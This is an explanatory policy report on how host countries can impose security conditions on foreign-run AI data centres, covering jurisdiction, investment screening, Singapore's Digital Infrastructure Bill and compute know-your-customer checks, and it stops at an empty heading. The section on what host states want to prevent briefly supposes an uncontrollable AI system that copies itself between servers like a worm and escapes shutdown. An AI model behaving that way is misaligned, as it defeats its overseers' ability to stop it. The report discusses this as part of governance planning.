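# Conditions host countries can attach to foreign data centres for safety and security

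## What is a foreign data centre, and who has authority over it?

A data centre is an industrial building, or group of buildings, that houses large numbers of computers and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. Banking, video streaming and email run from data centres. So does nearly all large-scale artificial intelligence (AI), because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips wired together as one machine. A data centre is foreign to its host country when the company that runs it, or that company's parent, has its headquarters in another country.

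The *host state* is the country where the data centre stands, and the *home state* is the country where its operator or the operator's parent company is based. Another government often has an interest too. This is the *supplier state*, usually the United States, whose export controls govern the chips inside.

A host state can attach conditions to things an operator wants, such as land, a grid connection and a permit. It can require the operator to verify who its customers are and who owns them, which banks call know-your-customer or KYC. It can also require incident reports, send inspectors and set a security standard. It can give itself a *last-resort shutdown power*, which lets it legally order an operator to switch off a data centre, or an AI system in it, in an emergency. When the state writes a duty into the permission to build or operate, the duty becomes a *licence condition*, and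 an operator that breaches it can lose that permission. To enforce any of this, the host must know who the operator is, which can be hard to establish.

### The companies in one building

At least five parties have a stake in a typical AI site: a landowner, a facility operator, a cloud provider, a tenant and a chip supplier. The facility operator runs the building, including its power supply, cooling and guards. The cloud provider owns the servers and rents out computing time on them over the internet. The tenant rents space, machines or computing time. The chip supplier sells the processors.

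One company can fill several of these roles. Pilz and Heim estimated in *Compute at Scale* (2023) that about 60% of data centres belonged to the company that owned the hardware inside. The other 40% were "colocation" sites, where a specialist company runs the building and other firms bring the machines. The largest cloud and internet companies, the "hyperscalers", own the buildings that house almost 60% of their capacity and lease the rest, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*.

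An invented example makes it easier to tell the parties apart. Maravia is a mid-sized coastal country with spare electricity and no large AI companies of its own. A 100-megawatt data centre stands beside its main port.

| Party | What it does at the site | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner (the port authority) | Leases out the ground | Maravia |
| Facility operator | Runs the building, power, cooling and guards | Singapore |
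| Cloud provider | Owns the servers and rents out computing time, through a Maravian subsidiary | Britain |
| Tenant | Trains an AI model and serves it to customers | Japan |
| Chip supplier | Designs and sells the processors | United States |

"Operator" can mean either the Singaporean company or the British one. The two companies know different things and control different systems, so a rule addressed to "the operator" may reach the wrong one.

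At a real site, ownership, operation and use can be split among several companies. At Sines, on the Portuguese coast south of Lisbon, investors bought the land and a Portuguese company, Start Campus, builds and runs the site, as its marketing chief told Capacity's *Data centre of the month* (2026). Nscale, a London company, owns the chips in the first building and Microsoft uses them, according to *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's tracking of large AI sites. Microsoft uses the capacity to serve its own customers, as Laxmidas (2026) reported in *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft*, so it is both a tenant and a cloud provider. If a Portuguese official asked who the customer was, Start Campus would name Nscale, Nscale would name Microsoft, and Microsoft would name a long list of businesses.

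The chain of companies in Jakarta was longer. The Wall Street Journal traced 2,304 advanced Nvidia chips from California to an American server builder and then to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, then rented the chips. Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, added that lawyers considered the deal entirely legal, although the United States did not allow the sale of those chips to China. Indosat is an affiliate of the Qatari group Ooredoo (Fortune, 2026), so calling it an "Indonesian operator" needs qualification.

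Leading AI companies also commonly rent their computing capacity. Cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The company that decides what a model is trained to do is therefore often a tenant and has no building of its own for a host state to visit.

The tenant rents *compute*, or computing power, which is measured in operations, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or megawatts of electricity. Megawatts are a rough measure because newer chips do more work per watt, but Pilz and Heim recommended them because companies hardly ever publish how fast their hardware runs. In 2023 they described a 100-megawatt data centre as large, and the one planned for Sines is 1,200 megawatts.

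### Territory and nationality

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, things and conduct. International law separates the authority to make rules from the authority to enforce them, and most of the consequences for data centres depend on that distinction.

A state may make rules for anything with which it has a "genuine connection", a phrase from the American legal restatement that Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains. A state may, for example, regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home or threatens its security. Territory and nationality matter most for a data centre among the recognised connections.

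Territory is the basic ground for jurisdiction. Maravia may regulate what happens on its soil, whoever does it, so its law covers the Singaporean company, the British company and the Japanese tenant's use of the machines. Nationality lets a state regulate its own people and companies when they act abroad, so Britain may pass a law about what British cloud providers do in Maravia. Governments already use this power over data. Tech Policy Press cites the US CLOUD Act, which compels American providers to disclose data they control wherever it is stored, and China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad.

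Subsidiaries make it harder to tell which states have authority over a data centre. The British provider works through a company registered in Maravia, and that company is formally a Maravian national. But some states extend their rules to foreign companies that their own nationals control. The United States does so in its sanctions regulations, and Ryngaert records in *International jurisdiction law* that it has kept the practice despite foreign protests.

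Both claims can be valid, and customary international law (the rules that arise from states' settled practice) does not rank them. An earlier edition of the American restatement held that international law required states to weigh their own interests against those of other states. Transnational Litigation Blog notes that the current edition rejected that view because state practice did not support it. Maravia therefore cannot argue that its law takes priority just because the data centre is on its territory.

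The host has the advantage in enforcement because a state can generally enforce its law only on its own territory. Ryngaert observes that this rule has come under pressure in cyberspace, but it still holds for premises, their contents and bank accounts. British police need Maravia's consent to enter the Maravian site, and Maravian inspectors likewise cannot search an office in London. The restriction hurts Maravia more than it may seem to, because Britain can act on the site without entering it, by giving the headquarters an order that it can carry out remotely.

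Maravia can reach only what is physical or local. It can enter the building, inspect the electrical equipment and question the technicians who live nearby. It can fine the subsidiary and, if necessary, freeze its bank account or intercept the money Maravian customers owe it. It can also have the grid company cut the power, but this is a crude measure because it stops every tenant at once.

It is much harder to inspect the work going on inside the machines. If the Japanese tenant encrypts its data and keeps the keys in Tokyo, Maravian officials can seize a hard drive but cannot read it. The cloud provider can see more. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. That is probably enough to work out whether a customer is training a large model or merely running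 one, and how much compute the job has used. It does not show what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Checking those things requires direct access to the customer's code and data, at least until better privacy-preserving methods exist.

Maravia also has no direct control over decisions made at headquarters. Managers in London decide which customers to accept and what software the servers run, and managers in Tokyo decide when to release the model. Maravia can penalise the local subsidiary for such a decision and hope that the penalty persuades headquarters to change it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes *legal sovereignty*, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from *operational sovereignty*, which is the practical ability to see what a system is doing, decide and act. A country that hosts a foreign data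 centre can have a great deal of legal sovereignty but very little operational sovereignty.

### How often the operator is foreign

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to measure this. The researchers searched for data centre projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, turned to ordinary web searches and industry databases where the tool found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. Using data up to the third quarter of 2024, they found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries and together worth about $360 billion.

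The researchers weighted projects by investment value as a stand-in for compute, assuming that a project costing twice as much has about twice the computing power. The number of chips would be a better weight, but most projects do not disclose it. Without any weighting, a university machine room would count as much as a giant campus.

| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
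|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% |
| China (including sites inside China) | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

US companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these make up almost half of the total value, so they are larger on average. Among projects reported to involve AI, the US companies' share of value rises to 56%.

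These numbers are rough, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. More than a third of the value has no known operator. Where the operator is known, US firms account for about 75%. Money is an imperfect proxy for compute, since bulk discounts and local building wages distort it, and Chinese projects are probably undercounted. The researchers' definition of an operator also covers both companies that run a facility and companies that provide its cloud service, so in Maravia the Singaporean and British firms would both qualify. Their estimate that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value is too high because it includes Chinese firms working inside China. Without those firms, the table's figures give about 49%.

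They also estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. They get this figure by adding the 54% of capacity located in the United States to 48% of the remaining 46%. The 76% estimate deserves less weight than the 48% because the 54% comes from Synergy, whose series measures hyperscale capacity, and hyperscalers hold only about half of all data centre capacity.

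Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though this includes chips in the United States. The Decoder reported that a University of Oxford team counted the places where nine large cloud companies offer AI chips, and found that US companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 of the 132 sites were in the United States, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, so at least 61 of the US-run sites must be abroad.

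In a typical host country, the foreign operator of a large AI site is most likely to be American. The home state and the supplier state will often be the same government, which then has two separate means of control over the site. Maravia, with a British cloud provider and American chips, has a more complicated set of foreign governments to deal with, but control over the site is less concentrated.

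### What host states want to prevent

The first worry is theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them has the model without having paid to develop it. Protection depends on the Singaporean company's guards, the British company's network security and the Japanese tenant's handling of its keys, and a thief needs only one of them to fail.

Misuse of rented compute is a different problem because the threat comes from the customer. Someone could rent the port's servers to develop a tool for cyberattacks, and the facility operator would notice only the electricity use. The cloud provider holds the account details and usage records, so any check on customers has to go through the provider.

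A breach of the supplier state's export rules may do no direct harm in the host country. But Maravia wants more chips in future, and it could lose its supply if it gets a reputation for letting restricted buyers in. Even the Jakarta deal, which broke no rule, drew objections from people who oppose Chinese access to American hardware.

Essential services can also come to depend on the site. If hospitals, banks and ministries run on models housed in one building, a fire or cyberattack there becomes a national problem. S&P Global warns that disruption of computing infrastructure can cascade into failures across several sectors. This risk also makes a host hesitate to use its strongest power, which is to cut off the site's electricity, because doing so would cause the same outage.

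The last is an AI system that its operator cannot stop. Heim and colleagues include uncontrollable systems among those a compute provider might have to disable, and give the example of one that behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The cloud provider could cut off the tenant's account, or Maravia could order the whole building shut down. Either step would stop the copies running at the port, but not any that had already reached a server in another country.

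## What legal routes let a host attach conditions?

Officials cannot impose a duty on a company merely because the duty would be sensible. They need a power that a law or a contract gives them. The choice of power determines when the duty starts, whether the state can tighten it later and what a breach costs the operator. Details differ between countries, but this is the usual pattern:

| Route | When the condition takes effect | Can the host change it later? | Usual penalty |
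|---|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | Before construction | Rarely, and often only with compensation | Enforcement notice, then prosecution |
| Grid connection | Before the site gets power | Sometimes, through new grid rules | Refusal or loss of the connection |
| Incentive contract | When both sides sign | Only if both sides agree | Repayment of the benefit |
| Investment screening | At purchase | Sometimes, depending on the order or agreement | Fine or forced sale |
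| Ownership limit | On entry and at each sale of shares | Yes, by changing the law | Refusal or loss of a licence |
| Critical infrastructure law | When the site passes a threshold or the state designates it | Yes, by new regulations | Fine |
| Operating licence | Throughout operation | Yes, usually after notice | Fine, suspension or loss of the licence |

Different public bodies usually hold these powers. In Maravia the port authority would sign the lease, the city would grant planning permission and a ministry would review any sale. The first office to meet the operator may lack the power to impose the condition that another office cares about most.

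### Before construction

A company needs planning permission to build a data centre, and the planning authority can attach conditions to it. English policy allows a condition only if it is necessary, precise, enforceable, reasonable and relevant to both planning and the development. A condition requiring a perimeter fence or limiting generator noise would meet these tests, but a duty to verify cloud customers probably would not, because it has nothing to do with the use of land.

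Planning permission usually attaches to the land, so its conditions still bind the next owner. It also constrains the host. An English authority that wants to tighten a permission it has already granted generally has to make a formal order and compensate the owner. The state has much more leverage before it grants permission, because it can withhold approval until its rules are ready. Thailand did this in 2026 when it froze approvals for new data centres, according to Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*.

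The grid connection gives a host more leverage, because an AI site cannot run without power. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told network companies to consider, before offering a data centre a connection, whether it could generate its own electricity and cut its consumption on request. Those conditions protect the electricity system, so a security condition would probably need a separate legal basis. A network company also has no staff who could judge whether an operator protects model weights properly.

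Contracts are more flexible, because a host can offer tax relief, cheap land or reserved power in exchange for almost any lawful promise that both sides accept. India's 2026 budget, for example, proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres, provided they serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Maravia's port authority could require customer verification in the lease, without waiting for parliament to pass a law.

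But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. If the Singaporean facility operator signs the lease, its conditions don't bind the British cloud provider unless the lease requires the operator to include them in its own contract with the provider. The port authority also cannot add conditions later if the risks change, unless the lease allows it. The usual remedy for a breach is to make the operator repay the benefit it received, which may not deter an operator that has already recovered its costs. A host can keep more leverage by granting the benefit year by year.

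### When a site changes hands

Investment screening lets a government review a purchase for national security risks and then approve it, block it or allow it on conditions. Governments attach conditions when the buyer creates a specific risk that they think they can manage.

In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation. If the committee finds a risk that conditions could resolve, it negotiates a *mitigation agreement* with the companies. The agreement might limit which employees can see sensitive data, and require the companies to have a government-approved security officer and pay for an outside auditor. One or more agencies then monitor compliance. If the committee thinks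 no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who may block it or order the buyer to sell.

These agreements can last for years, and breaches are expensive. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which the German company Deutsche Telekom controls, for breaking an agreement from its merger with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and not reported some incidents promptly. The maximum penalty for a breach is now at least $5 million and can be as high as the value of the deal.

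Britain reaches a similar result by order, without needing the buyer's agreement. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive activities, which include some kinds of data infrastructure. A notifiable deal that goes ahead without approval is legally void. After an in-depth review, and normally after hearing from the companies, a minister can issue a final order with conditions. The minister must keep the order under review and can vary or revoke it. A company that breaches the order risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

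CFIUS has dealt publicly with one specialised data centre, a cryptocurrency mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming. MineOne, a majority Chinese-owned company, bought the land in 2022 without notifying the committee. The company then installed mining equipment within a mile of an air force base that controls nuclear missiles. The committee learned of the purchase from a public tip. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to remove the equipment and sell the land. The case shows that a government can act after a purchase, but the order came almost two years later and depended on the tip.

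Screening has a larger gap for AI data centres, many of which are new buildings. CFIUS generally reviews purchases of existing businesses, so a foreign company that builds from scratch can avoid review unless the land is near a sensitive site. The British government can review purchases and leases of land, but buyers have no general duty to notify it. Screening also suits one-off conditions, such as installing a security system, better than continuing ones, such as checking customers. In February 2025 President Trump told agencies to stop using open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries and to prefer concrete steps that a company can complete by a set date.

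A host can go further and limit how much of the business foreigners may own. China has long kept foreign companies from running public cloud services there on their own. A local company, 21Vianet, therefore operates Microsoft's Chinese cloud service, and in 2017 Amazon agreed to sell the hardware of its Beijing cloud service to its partner Sinnet for up to 2 billion yuan. Since April 2024, a pilot scheme has let foreign companies wholly own data centre businesses in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan.

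A limit of this kind puts the operator's managers, records and bank accounts within the host's reach, but the software and the engineers who understand it may still come from abroad. The limit also requires a local company that can run the site, which Maravia may not have. A host can apply a limit to newcomers fairly easily, but forcing an existing owner to sell is much more drastic, and the state may have to pay compensation.

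### While the site is running

Critical infrastructure law is based on the harm an outage would cause. The state lists services the country depends on and requires their providers to manage risks and report serious incidents. It can apply these duties to existing sites, and it can usually update the duties by regulation. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill uses this route, and one clause MPs debated in June 2026 would require a review of the risks from foreign state ownership of regulated companies, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

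These laws are designed to keep services running and networks secure, so they contain few rules on what customers do with the machines. A tenant could, for example, rent servers to develop a cyberattack tool without causing an outage at the data centre.

An operating licence can cover more, because its conditions don't have to relate to outages. But the host must first pass a licensing law and then employ people who understand data centres well enough to enforce it.

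### Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill

Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. The bill combines an operating licence with critical infrastructure duties and makes some incentive bargains enforceable. The government wanted it largely because of outages. In October 2023, a cooling failure at one data centre disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions to fail, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026).

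Singapore already had voluntary guidelines. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who presented the Digital Infrastructure Bill, told Parliament that they had raised standards but could not ensure consistent results across the industry (AsiaOne, *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments*, 2026). He said the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), would license large providers and could raise the requirements over time.

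After the vote, the law still needs a start date, which the minister sets by a notice in the official Gazette under Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026. From the start date, existing operators have six months to apply for a licence and may keep running while IMDA considers their applications.

The bill, as introduced in September, creates two licences. Both are based on a data centre's *critical IT load*, the maximum power it can supply to computing equipment, not counting power for cooling.

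| | Foundational licence | Data centre licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Data centres of at least 10 MW that serve other companies, and cloud providers that average at least S$100 million a year from Singapore users over three years | Data centres of at least 3 MW, with exemptions for some public, university and utility sites |
| Main duties | Physical security and cybersecurity, measures against interruptions, recovery plans, incident reports | Energy efficiency, regular compliance reports, notice of ownership changes |
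| Highest fine | S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher | The same |

About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres pass the thresholds for the foundational licence, Lee reported. One site can need both licences.

For the data centre licence, the bill also defines the operator as whoever has the greatest authority over the site's operating, maintenance and environmental policies. A regulator can therefore hold one company responsible, even when several share the building. At the port in Maravia, that company would almost certainly be the Singaporean facility operator.

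The British cloud provider might not need a licence. The S$100 million licensing test counts only revenue from users in Singapore, so a provider that rented space in somebody else's building and sold AI computing mainly to customers abroad could stay below it. The facility operator would still need a foundational licence, but its duties would probably not extend to the provider's servers, which hold the model weights. *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), MDDI's reply to industry comments, says that customer-owned equipment beyond the operator's control would not be covered.

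The foundational licence also does not cover a data centre that a company uses solely for its own purposes. A developer that trained a model for itself in its own 100-megawatt building would need only the data centre licence, whose duties mostly concern energy and water. These gaps make sense in a law about outages, because stopping a private training run need not disrupt services such as banking. But a host that copied the thresholds to prevent theft or misuse would miss some of the sites it cared about most.

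#### Conditions and penalties

The bill contains no express duty to verify customers or control what they run, but it lets IMDA attach "any conditions that the Authority may determine" to all licensees, a class of them or a single company. IMDA could try to require customer verification this way, although an operator might object that the condition had little to do with the law's purpose. A host that wants such a duty would be safer writing it into the act.

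IMDA can also change conditions after it has granted a licence. It must normally give reasons and allow at least 28 days for objections, which it must consider but may reject. It can change a data centre licence immediately if something serious has damaged the integrity of the site's operation. An operator can ask IMDA to reconsider and then appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. The operator must normally comply in the meantime.

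Singapore's maximum fine is S$1 million or 10 per cent of a company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. A subsidiary with a local turnover of S$30 million would therefore risk at most S$3 million, however large its parent company's turnover, while a large AI data centre costs billions. Britain's investment law avoids this problem by counting worldwide turnover. Singapore's maximum fine for ignoring one of IMDA's written directions is lower, at S$100,000.

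IMDA's only serious leverage is therefore the licence itself. It can suspend a licence for up to a year or revoke it, but it must give the operator a chance to respond and wait at least 14 days after serving the order. For a data centre licence, it also has the less severe option of reducing the power that the site may supply to its computers. A regulator could use that to penalise a breach without cutting off every customer, if the operator could choose which machines to turn off.

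An applicant for a licence must also have an office in Singapore and at least one director or manager who is a citizen, a permanent resident or ordinarily resident there, which gives IMDA somebody within its legal reach. IMDA can refuse any applicant on national security grounds. A data centre licensee must report any acquisition of 5% of its shares or votes, or of indirect control, within seven days of learning about it. Companies argued that 5% was too low, since a passive fund can own that much without having any influence. MDDI kept the figure because Singapore also uses it for banks, telecoms and energy. The licensee only has to report the acquisition, but IMDA could respond by changing the licence conditions or, in a grave case, revoking the licence.

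#### What later rules will decide

Most of the security requirements do not exist yet. The bill requires a licensee to adopt security measures, make recovery plans and report incidents "as may be prescribed", so regulations and codes of practice will specify how strong a fence must be, which incidents count and how soon a company must report them. MDDI plans separate codes for cloud data centres and for colocation sites, and intends to accept existing international certificates where it can. The government still has to explain how it will count a cloud provider's Singapore revenue.

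This approach lets IMDA update technical rules without going back to Parliament, but it also means nobody can yet judge how demanding the law will be. A code could require serious protection against theft or accept a certificate that most large operators already hold.

#### Enforcing a bargain

Singapore, where land and electricity are scarce, paused new data centres in 2019 and then held two rounds of limited tenders, according to Eco-Business' *Singapore sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules*. Companies compete for capacity by promising investment or clean energy. In August 2026, four operators won 200 megawatts, Lee reported.

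The bill lets IMDA turn such promises into licence conditions. A broken promise can then lead to a fine or the loss of the licence, as well as any remedy in the original agreement. These conditions will generally not apply to existing data centres, which made no such promises.

The bill also lets IMDA take away the profit from breaking one kind of promise. Suppose an operator agrees to limit its use of electricity from gas, then exceeds the limit. Keeping the promise would have cost it S$60 million in electricity, but it spent only S$45 million on electricity and S$3 million on carbon credits, so it saved S$12 million. IMDA can order it to pay up to that amount and to hand over credits for the extra emissions. A host could use the same method for security by recovering what an operator saved on guards or audits, but those savings would be harder to calculate than savings on electricity.

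### Which routes can single out foreign operators?

Ownership limits by definition treat foreign companies differently, and CFIUS reviews only foreign buyers. Britain's investment law applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, but ministers can consider who the buyer is and which government might influence it. Chinese buyers have made up a far larger share of in-depth reviews under the law than of notifications.

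Planning and grid rules normally have to apply to everyone, because a site's effect on the land and the electricity system doesn't depend on where its owner is based. A host has more freedom over incentives because it can choose which companies to bargain with, though domestic law may require an open tender. Treaties may restrict discrimination in any of these routes.

Licensing and critical infrastructure laws usually apply to everyone who runs a certain kind of service. Singapore's rules cover both local and foreign companies, and a foreigner who lives in Singapore can serve as the required local manager. But the exemptions from the data centre licence mainly help Singapore's own public bodies, universities and utilities. IMDA can also write a condition for one company, which would let it impose a stricter duty on a particular foreign operator. Such a condition would be easier to defend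 if it were based on a risk at that company's site, such as a record of security failures, rather than on the company's nationality.

A host often does not need to mention nationality, because a size threshold will cover the largest foreign companies anyway. Singapore has not named the cloud providers that its S$100 million test will cover, but Lee lists the American providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud among those large enough.

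## Can a host make operators verify large compute customers?

A host can require operators to verify their customers, and India has done so since 2022. Writing the duty into law is fairly easy, but it is harder to apply it to customers that split their orders or rent through another company. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister could not see which law he would use to investigate a tenant accused of supplying Chinese users.

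### How a check works

Suppose Corvane, an invented company, asks to rent 10,000 AI chips from the British cloud provider at Maravia's port for most of a year. The company that signs the contract with the customer is the most natural one to do the check, and here that is the cloud provider. But if Corvane brought its own servers and rented only space and power, it would sign with the Singaporean facility operator, and the cloud provider might never hear of Corvane. Maravia's rule therefore has to cover both companies.

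The provider first confirms that Corvane exists and identifies who runs it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests collecting proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers, then checking them against government registers. The provider would also ask, in general terms, what Corvane wants the computing power for.

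Then the provider looks for the *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control the company. A common test, which Egan and Heim borrowed from American company law, covers anyone who holds at least 25% of the company, directly or indirectly, or who has substantial control over it. Suppose a holding company owns half of Corvane, and one woman owns 60% of the holding company. Her indirect share is 60% of 50%, or 30%, so the provider must identify her. If five partners each held 20%, nobody would reach 25%, and the provider would have to find out who makes the decisions. A company listed on a stock exchange may have no beneficial owner under this test, so the provider should also record the name of the ultimate parent company.

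Most customers rent too few chips to justify the full check, so Egan and Heim would apply it only above a set number of operations. Providers can work out each customer's total from the chip-hours they bill. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. It would know about an order as large as Corvane's before the computing started, because customers usually have to negotiate orders of that size with a sales team.

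The provider keeps the documents, a note of how it checked them and a running total of the compute. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, it reports only customers that match a risk profile the government has set. Such a customer might be on a sanctions list, have unclear funding or want far more compute than today's leading models need.

If the provider still cannot verify Corvane when Corvane's usage reaches the threshold, the provider must cut off its access. The government could also order a provider to suspend a customer that broke the rules. An honest company can fail a check because of an error in a register, so the rule should also specify how the company can appeal and how much compute it may use in the meantime.

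### From banks to the cloud

Egan and Heim wrote their proposal for the US government, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 but had not stopped Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. They opposed a complete ban on renting, arguing that a provider can end a rental at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. They suggested setting the first threshold at about the amount of compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023.

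The idea of making operators verify customers comes from banking, where such rules have a mixed record. American banks had to report large cash transactions, but regulators did not enforce the duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also became more evasive. Some split their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and the United States eventually made that a crime. Maravia would probably have to penalise an operator early for the others to take the duty seriously.

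In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues described a wider role for cloud providers. Providers would act as record keepers, tracking who uses large amounts of compute and giving governments some of that information. They would also act as enforcers, able to limit or end a customer's access if it broke the rules.

### The American proposal

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed making customer verification a legal requirement. Its main concern was hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American cloud providers to verify all their foreign customers, including those on free trials, and to report any who trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The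 department left the exact size of such a model to later rules.

The proposal would also have required American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

A host such as Maravia could not have relied on the American rule to check customers at its port. The department did not count an American provider's foreign subsidiaries as American providers, so a company that ran the site through a Maravian subsidiary might have escaped the main duty. The rule would also have exempted American customers from verification.

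Some companies objected to the cost and warned that honest AI developers would move to providers outside the United States, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, doubted that the checks would stop capable attackers. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time.

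Identity checks on small rentals are unlikely to achieve much, because a hacker who needs one server can use a stolen account. Renting 10,000 chips for months with a stolen account would be much harder, because somebody has to negotiate the contract and pay tens of millions of dollars. A well-funded buyer could still hide behind a shell company, so the provider has to trace the company's owners as well as check the name on the account.

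The department does not appear to have finalised the rule by early December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI training reports, which was part of the rule's legal basis. The 2021 order behind the identity checks is still in place, and a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited it in March. The department could therefore finish the identity checks, but it would probably need new authority for the training reports.

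### How much compute is "large"?

California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. A host could use the same threshold for customer verification.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. In a real training run it might reach 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. On 10,000 chips, it would take 289 days.

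Newer chips are much faster. Nvidia's B200, from the same Blackwell generation as the chips in the Jakarta deal, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which developers now use for part of their training. The table assumes that every chip reaches 40% of its peak speed.

| Chip | Useful operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Time on 10,000 chips |
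|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | 289 days |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 31 million | 129 days |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | 15 million | 64 days |

If Maravia had set its threshold at 70 million chip-hours when the H100 was new, a customer with B200s could now do more than twice as much training before anyone checked it. A threshold in operations wouldn't loosen as chips get faster, but Maravia would still have to review it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

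The rule must also set the period over which the provider counts a customer's operations. A customer with 1,000 B200s would reach 10^26 operations after about three and a half years, even if it only ran a customer service chatbot. Counting over 12 months would exclude that customer but still include a company that ran a very popular model on 10,000 chips without training anything, so the provider would have to ask customers what the compute was for. Egan and Heim focused on training and left open how to treat large-scale use of finished models.

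Besides the final training run, a developer uses compute for experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim noted that the total can be two to four times what the final run needs. A threshold based on a customer's total usage would therefore trigger a check earlier than one based on a single run, and the provider can measure total usage more easily.

### Splitting the order

Suppose Corvane wants to avoid the check. It sets up ten companies, and each opens an account and rents 1,000 H100s for 289 days. Each account uses 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so none reaches the 50% warning. Together, the accounts provide enough computing to train a model that needs 10^26 operations.

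The remedy is to add up the compute used by accounts that share an owner. If the provider knows that the same woman is behind all ten companies, it counts 10 × 10^25 = 10^26 operations, and Corvane has to go through the full check. But the provider can only do this if it already knows who owns the smaller accounts. The host therefore needs two levels of verification, with a quick ownership check for fairly modest orders and a thorough one at the threshold. Egan and Heim proposed something similar, combining light checks on all cloud customers with stricter ones for the largest.

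American export law already adds up computing power by owner. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 counts the computing power that linked data centres provide to companies with Chinese parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Corvane could also spread its ten accounts among ten providers, each of which would see only its own share. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information, although competition law might restrict this. They pointed to a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. A simpler option would be for the host to make every provider report owners and usage totals to one regulator, which would add up the usage for each owner.

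The regulator would still miss accounts in other countries. However, splitting a run this way is technically harder, because training works best when all the chips are on one fast network. Developers are getting better at training across several sites, but it is still easier to put all ten accounts in one building. The provider could then notice that ten supposedly unrelated customers wanted neighbouring machines and were sending each other huge amounts of data.

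#### Renting through a reseller

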